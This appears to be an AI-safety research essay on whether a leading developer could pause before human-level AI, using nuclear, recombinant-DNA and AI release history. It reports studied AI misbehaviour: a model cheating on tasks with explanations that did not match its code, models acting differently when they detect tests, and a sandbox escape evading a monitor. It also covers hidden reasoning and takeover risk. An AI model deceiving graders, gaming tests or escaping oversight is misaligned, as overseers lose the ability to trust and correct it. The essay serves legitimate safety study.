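The Soviet Union obtained about 10,000 pages of material on the American and British bomb projects. Its most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, who supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that people often estimate the material saved the Soviet project one to two years. The historian David Holloway thinks it saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995).

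Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project. Soviet scientists didn't entirely trust the stolen information, so they repeated all the work themselves. Most of the project's effort went into producing uranium and plutonium, which the spies helped with less.

Spying doesn't fully explain the bad forecasts either. If it saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the country would otherwise have had a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still two to three years before the date American analysts thought most likely. Spying would then explain a quarter to a half of the analysts' error.

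Stolen plans were also of little use until the Soviet government decided to spend heavily on building a bomb. Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. In early 1945 the Soviet project still employed perhaps 1,000 people. Stalin made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, most of them miners, prospectors and builders.

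The Americans also revealed a lot themselves. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, they published the Smyth Report, a general account of how they had made the bombs. A later edition left out one sentence about a problem that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors from working. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two editions and learned from the omission that the problem was important.

Ord infers from this history that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, key AI ideas would leak to rivals within about two months to two years, leaving almost no lead to use for safety work. He concludes that safety research can't wait until AI is nearly as capable as people.

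The conclusion may be right, but the atomic bomb supports it less than it seems to. The Soviet Union had some of the best spies in history and was still four years behind, because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Ideas can leak much faster than a rival can use them. But an AI developer can use stolen ideas or weights much sooner, so Ord's warning applies more to AI than to the bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb

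The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to call for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, consulted its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. In October 1949, all eight members present advised against such an effort.

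The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop it. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", and they saw a chance to limit war by setting an example. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to make the promise depend on the Soviet response.

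The committee didn't assume that the United States would stay ahead. The majority said it was by no means certain that the Soviet Union could build the weapon within ten years, but they also considered what would happen if it did. They argued that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. On this view, the leader could afford to come second. (The committee was not against nuclear weapons in general, and the same report called for more atomic bombs, including ones for use on the battlefield.)

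Fermi and Rabi also addressed the problem of cheating. They thought other countries could probably detect a test, even without inspectors, and the committee believed nobody could develop the weapon without testing it. A ban on tests would therefore have been close to a ban on the weapon. The idea was realistic, since an American aircraft had picked up traces of the Soviet atomic test five days afterward. Training a more capable AI model does not release comparable traces into the air.

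The scientists could only advise. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners wrote that they could not make the final decision themselves. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to continue. According to a State Department official's later account, the meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and said that this left no choice.

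Fuchs had signed a confession four days before Truman's January order. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says that it definitely influenced a second one. The news that a rival had stolen its work made the leader hurry, though such news could also make a leader more careful.

The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon nine months later, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. Ord points out that the Soviet device got most of its power from ordinary fission, and that the first "true" Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955. The American lead was nine months or three years, depending on which Soviet test you count. The size of a lead in AI likewise depends on which benchmark you use.

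Nobody knows whether American restraint would have worked. The two countries began their high-priority programmes at about the same time, so the Soviet Union was not simply copying an American decision. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon, later wrote that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the committee had never relied on the Soviet Union holding back too. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), an article on the declassified report, says in its introduction that the committee's opposition seemed to have been basically correct.

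### Why could biologists stop?

The best-known successful pause in science began at one leading laboratory and concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. His decision didn't stop other researchers from working on recombinant DNA. Two years later, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen became the first to grow it in bacteria, though they used less worrying genes.

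In July 1974, Berg and other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or adding DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that depended on the risk. For example, riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them.

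Several things made it easier for these scientists to stop than it would be for an AI company. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the leading researchers knew one another. Most of them relied on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the moratorium risked losing both funding and reputation. The letter covered only some experiments, so researchers had plenty of other work to do. It also promised a conference that would decide how to restart the paused experiments, so nobody had to give them up for good.

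There was also little money at stake, although that was changing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* reports that in 2008 Berg doubted such a conference could succeed again. He thought scientists had to act before companies dominated the research, and companies already dominate AI research.

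The claim that everyone observed the moratorium can only describe research that other scientists knew about. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret biological weapons programme that would later use genetic engineering, and nobody at Asilomar could have checked what it was doing.

Scientists did millions of these experiments over the following 20 years without any documented harm to public health. The precautions may have worked, but most biologists now think the danger was small to begin with. The pause is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop together, but not that seven months is enough to make a really dangerous technology safe.

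### GPT-2 and its copies

AI developers had also held back models well before 2026. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It feared that people would use the full 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce spam and fake news, so it published only a much smaller version. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work and said it would discuss the policy again in six months.

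The six months turned out to be about the length of OpenAI's lead. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made a copy of GPT-2 and would publish it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. But on 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their own model of the same size, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

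Leahy's decision is a small piece of evidence that a leader's restraint can persuade a follower. But it made little difference, because one other team published a copy. OpenAI also spent none of its research lead, since it went on to build GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, and described it in May 2020.

### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of selling it, partly because it didn't want to speed up the race. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which attracted an estimated 100 million users within about two months and led other technology companies to rush to release their own chatbots. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

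Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot race by about eight months at most, and perhaps less, because we don't know how much attention an earlier release of Claude would have attracted. Holding back gave OpenAI the chance to become the best-known company in the field. Anthropic's later growth suggests that the loss wasn't permanent, but nobody could have known that in 2022.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was ahead. Its chatbot was better than any the public could use, but OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT. So for part of the time that Anthropic was holding Claude back, its main rival had a stronger model that outsiders knew little or nothing about.

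### The months before GPT-4

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts tried to make the model misbehave, and OpenAI trained it to refuse more of the requests the experts had found dangerous. But Microsoft had already put a version into its Bing search engine in February, and that version threatened and insulted some users, so the testing period was not quite as careful as one would expect from the dates.

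OpenAI also considered waiting longer. In its safety report on GPT-4, the company said it had asked expert forecasters how the release might speed up the race. They predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce this effect, as would a quieter launch, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

A week later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a pause, and the company kept working on other improvements.

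No rival clearly passed GPT-4 until around March 2024, a year after its release. OpenAI could therefore probably have stopped all capability research for six months after the release and still been about six months ahead when it resumed. This is the clearest known case of an AI developer with a long enough lead to pause alone and stay ahead. But OpenAI couldn't know at the time how long its rivals would take, and it believed that Google, which had far more money and computers, might catch up at any time.

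### Where did restraint last?

The cases differ in what the leader held back and in how the restraint was supposed to end.

| Case | What leaders held back | Who else could have gone ahead | What was meant to end it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Certain experiments | A small number of laboratories | A conference to agree on precautions | 7 months |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | Anyone with the skill and about $50,000 | OpenAI's review of misuse | Nearly 9 months |
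| Claude, 2022–23 | A product | OpenAI, and perhaps Google | A smaller gap to public models | About a year |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | A product | As it turned out, nobody for about a year | OpenAI's own testing | 7 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Nothing, because Truman rejected the advice | The Soviet Union | Nothing, or a Soviet refusal to join | It never began |

In every case where restraint lasted, it covered only part of the work, and people had reason to expect it to end. The majority of the General Advisory Committee made a much harder request, to permanently give up a weapon that a hostile country might be building. A pause of a few months near human-level AI is more like the cases where restraint lasted.

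Only the biologists stopped research, though, and they did it together. The AI companies delayed releases while their research continued, so we can't tell from these cases whether a company would give up its lead in capability. The AI systems were also much weaker, so a company that misjudged GPT-2 risked more spam, not the loss of control that might follow from misjudging a human-level system.

It also mattered a great deal who made the decision. The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA ran the experiments themselves, so they could stop on their own. At Los Alamos, a worried scientist could only leave, and in 1949 scientists could only advise on the hydrogen bomb. Truman made that decision, and hearing that a rival could build the weapon was enough to persuade him, without evidence that it was about to. The heads of AI companies are closer to the biologists' position because they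 can stop their own research, but governments may take more of these decisions as AI becomes more important to national power.

AI shares some of the conditions that helped the biologists. Only a few companies are close to the front, and their leading researchers often know one another. But far more money is at stake in AI, and nobody can change that. Planning how to resume is easier. Berg and his colleagues announced from the start how they would decide when to begin again, and an AI company could do the same by publishing, before it pauses, the tests its system would have to pass.

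## Would a few months of safety work be enough?

Suppose the first five conditions hold, and a careful company has stopped with three months to spend. The plan then depends on the sixth condition, that the company can use those months to improve safety. AI will do much of the safety work, but some of that work will take nearly as long as it does now.

### What can AI speed up?

Thousands of AI assistants can split some kinds of safety work between them. They can look for faults in training tasks, write new tests, attack the company's defences and repair its code. Ten times as many assistants would finish most of this work much sooner.

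Long experiments don't get shorter in the same way. If retraining a model and studying the result takes six weeks, the company has time for two attempts in three months, and only the second can build on the first, however many assistants it has. It could train several versions side by side if it had enough chips, but it would have to design them all before seeing any results.

Other work has to wait for people to check it. A hundred researchers who each check one result a day will check about 6,000 in three months. If the AI assistants produce 60,000 in that time, the researchers must either leave nine-tenths of them unchecked or let AI check them, and nobody yet knows whether that AI is trustworthy.

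People can't speed up their checking by relying on a model's account of its own work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempted it to cheat. An automated grader flagged some of its solutions, but the model's explanations were so plausible that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the explanations didn't match the code.

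Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much the slow parts of a job hold back the whole. If AI can't speed up a share *f* of the work but makes the rest *k* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*)

times as fast. Take ten days of safety research, three of which AI can't shorten. If AI does the other seven days' work ten times as fast, the job takes 3.7 days, so it goes only 2.7 times as fast. The table shows how many months of ordinary safety work would fit into a three-month pause.

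| Share that AI can't speed up | The rest goes 10 times as fast | The rest goes 100 times as fast | The rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 15.8 | 27.5 | 30 |
| 30 percent | 8.1 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6 |

If 30 percent of the work can't be sped up, doing the rest 100 times as fast instead of 10 adds less than two months' worth of work. Cutting that share to 10 percent adds nearly eight months' worth, even if the rest is still only 10 times as fast. A company preparing for a pause should therefore look for quicker experiments and train more people to check results, as well as building better AI researchers.

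Greenblatt's rule from the *AI 2040* roadmap raises the speed-up in labour to the power 0.6, which gives higher estimates than a fixed share when the speed-up is large. For a tenfold speed-up in labour, the rule gives an overall speed-up of about 4, the same as a fixed share of 17 percent. For a hundredfold speed-up, it gives 16, while the fixed share gives less than 6. The rule has no ceiling, so it makes sense only if researchers keep finding ways around the slow steps. They may well find some, but Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind as AI speeds up.

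A pause also frees computing power. On a Lawfare podcast in August 2026, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast. If a pause gave safety researchers ten times their usual share, and their work sped up by the same amount, they could do about nine months of work in three, even without better AI assistants. But his guess was about AI research in general, and more computing power wouldn't speed up the reading that people have to do themselves.

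### How much time do researchers think it would take?

Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. He expects it to take more than a year. He gave his reasons in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A misaligned AI that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to, so developers can't count on quick feedback about their mistakes. Developers may also change methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and redo training runs each time. Safe systems may take longer to build, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without. He also asked when anything this difficult had ever taken three months.

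His point about hidden failures is the hardest to answer, because extra labour doesn't help much if nobody can tell which systems are failing. The historical comparison is weaker, since no earlier project had AIs to help with the research. The point about repeated restarts concerns the whole path to superintelligence, but a company that pauses before the handoff has an easier task, because it needs only a system trustworthy enough to continue the work.

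Kokotajlo said that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did all the research. He found it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years if they were aligned. In three months, they would do 25 billion researcher-years of thinking. That is roughly the total hoped for on alignment in *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of *AI 2027* ("tens of billions of researcher-years"). If only thinking took time, three months would nearly be enough. Kokotajlo's estimate of a few years therefore makes sense only if much of the work is hard to speed up.

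A company pausing alone would have far fewer AI researchers, and it wouldn't know at the start whether they were aligned. The essay calls this "a sort of bootstraps problem". Much like the roadmap, it proposes putting the AI researchers to work under safeguards and using the results to make them more trustworthy before giving them harder problems. The essay allows about ten years for this and the research that follows.

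Kokotajlo's colleagues are also pessimistic about short pauses. Thomas Larsen, who led the *AI 2040* project, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", rather than a single year. He and Greenblatt wrote in their roadmap that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a few months of lead can't provide a high degree of safety.

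In his 2025 post on the plans, Greenblatt estimated a 7 percent risk of AI takeover under Plan A, which gains ten years, and 75 percent under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a serious effort. We can't tell from these figures how much an extra month would reduce the risk, because the plans also differ in political will and quality of work. Kokotajlo is less confident in Plan A and estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if that plan is carried out.

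Other researchers expect to make progress by trial and error. Under a plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the company would audit a model in several ways during training, including by examining its internal workings. If an audit found signs of misalignment, staff would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning, and try again until the model appeared well aligned. Repeating fine-tuning is much quicker than building a new model, so a company might manage several rounds in three months. If the model kept failing in the same ways, the company would change its approach and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

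At the other extreme, some people think a pause of this length wouldn't matter. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* is by someone who worked on alignment for three and a half years, then switched to promoting an international halt because "there's not enough time left". In the discussion below the post, the writer says that useful progress currently takes a special kind of genius. If so, thousands of ordinary AI researchers might produce a great deal of work in three months without solving the problem.

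*What's the short timeline plan?* discusses what to tell a company that expects to build human-level AI soon and won't accept more than a three-month delay. The author offers some suggestions but doesn't "think they are anywhere near sufficient".

A good survey of researchers would show how much they expect each extra month or year to raise the chance of success. Supporters of Plan A have said they were attempting such a survey among the thinkers they most respect, but they don't seem to have published any results. Respondents chosen that way might also share many of the group's assumptions. For now, the estimates come from a handful of people, several of whom work together.

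### How would the company know when to resume?

A company could decide to continue as soon as its system passes a set of tests. This is sensible, but an untrustworthy system could also pass, and a longer pause doesn't fix that. Suppose each attempt at alignment has a 30 percent chance of producing a trustworthy system. Every trustworthy system passes the tests, but so do 20 percent of the untrustworthy ones. Then only 68 percent of the systems that pass are trustworthy.

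With time for four attempts instead of two, the chance that some system passes rises from 69 to 90 percent. But a system that passes is no more likely to be trustworthy, so the chance of handing over to an untrustworthy one also rises, from 22 to 29 percent. Better tests help more. If they passed only 10 percent of untrustworthy systems, 81 percent of the systems that passed would be trustworthy. The company should therefore spend a good part of its pause trying to get untrustworthy systems past its own tests, for example by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether they pass.

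Capable models may recognise when someone is testing them. In one task that tempted models to cheat, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time. The rate fell to 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated 57 percent of the time without it and 53 percent with it. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

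Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. The effect of knowing the purpose may explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed part of the test's purpose. A company at the end of a pause could therefore reject a system that would behave well in use, or accept one that had correctly inferred what the test measured.

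Developers also watch what models do outside tests, usually with another AI that reads the models' actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report on how this oversight might weaken, based partly on interviews with 25 experts. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

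One of those properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. In another test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

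The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The researchers also used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring is still useful, as the institute says, but it isn't reliable enough to settle whether to make a handoff.

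The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-written text can give models more control over what they do write. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

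This weakens the case for waiting until the threshold to pause. The leader would have more capable AI assistants by then, but would find it harder to see what they were doing. If checking their work took twice as long, much of the benefit of waiting could disappear. The leader could at least develop its monitoring methods earlier, while it can still compare their results with what models write.

Who judges the results also matters, because a company with a rival close behind will want its system to pass. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, such as that monitors cover every internal use of AI and would notice if a model began operating without permission. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has announced a first pilot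 of this approach with OpenAI. Competition is less likely to sway outside evaluators, but they would still be relying on tests that a capable model might recognise.

### What could a few months still achieve?

A pause can be very worthwhile even if it is far too short to make success likely. Suppose the safety work required for the handoff is equally likely to take 1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000 months at the ordinary pace. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *W* months' worth of work is enough is log₁₀(*W*)/3. The table is for a company that would do ten months' worth without a pause and would work 2.7 times as fast during one.

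| Length of pause | Total safety work, in ordinary months | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 33 percent |
| 3 months | 18 | 42 percent |
| 1 year | 42 | 54 percent |
| 10 years | 334 | 84 percent |

With these invented odds, the first three months add about three percentage points each, while each month between the first year and the tenth adds less than a third of a point. So a company could be right to take three months even if Kokotajlo is right that they are nowhere near enough. Someone certain that the work would take at least 100 ordinary months should expect no benefit from a three-month pause, and someone certain that it would take less than ten should think the pause unnecessary.

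Some of the benefit is fairly predictable. A company that has found faulty training tasks or gaps in its containment, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, knows what to fix and can test most of the repairs. *Ten people on the inside* argues that even ten thoughtful safety staff with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from a careless developer. If so, a whole company working on safety for a few months should reduce it further, though the easiest improvements come first and a careful company may already have made them.

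A pause could also produce evidence that persuades governments to agree to a much longer slowdown. For example, researchers might catch their system scheming, or show that repeated attempts to align it fail in the same way. A comment on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes a strategy of building alarming demonstrations, using them to rally world leaders, and then using up the lead. By the table's estimates, the safety work in a three-month pause adds about nine percentage points, and extending the pause to ten years would add another 42. If the chance of such an extension is more than about one in five, the evidence from the pause is worth more than the safety work.

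That chance is hard to estimate and may be much lower. The evidence might be ambiguous, or a government might respond by taking over the project and racing faster. The company might also find nothing. A badly run pause could be worse than none, because if a misaligned system passed every test, the company would be more confident than before and might hand over sooner than if it had never looked.

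A slowdown can also last too long. *Introducing Plan A* warns that during a very long one, the agreement could break down, a country could use hidden chips to catch up, or better hardware could let small groups build dangerous AI. But these risks build up over a decade or more, so they count against an indefinite pause much more than against one of a few months.

### Who would control the result?

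Alignment doesn't settle whose intentions the AI should follow. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that automating AI research is "also a power grab", even if the developer keeps perfect control. A chief executive with many obedient superintelligent systems might be able to take over the country. Well before then, a chatbot with 100 million American users could secretly favour one candidate in an election.

In this respect, a successful pause could make things worse. If it taught the company to make AI reliably obedient but didn't limit what its leaders could ask for, they would have more power than if they were still unsure whether their system would obey. People who trust those leaders may accept this, especially if the alternative is losing control to the AI, which Kokotajlo also considers the greater danger, but most of the world would have no say.

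A leader could use some of the pause to publish the values it is training into its AI and let outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. It would find it harder to give up its advantage, because a company pausing alone needs to keep its rivals behind until after the handoff. Plan A, by contrast, would have developers publish their research so that companies in several countries could catch up.
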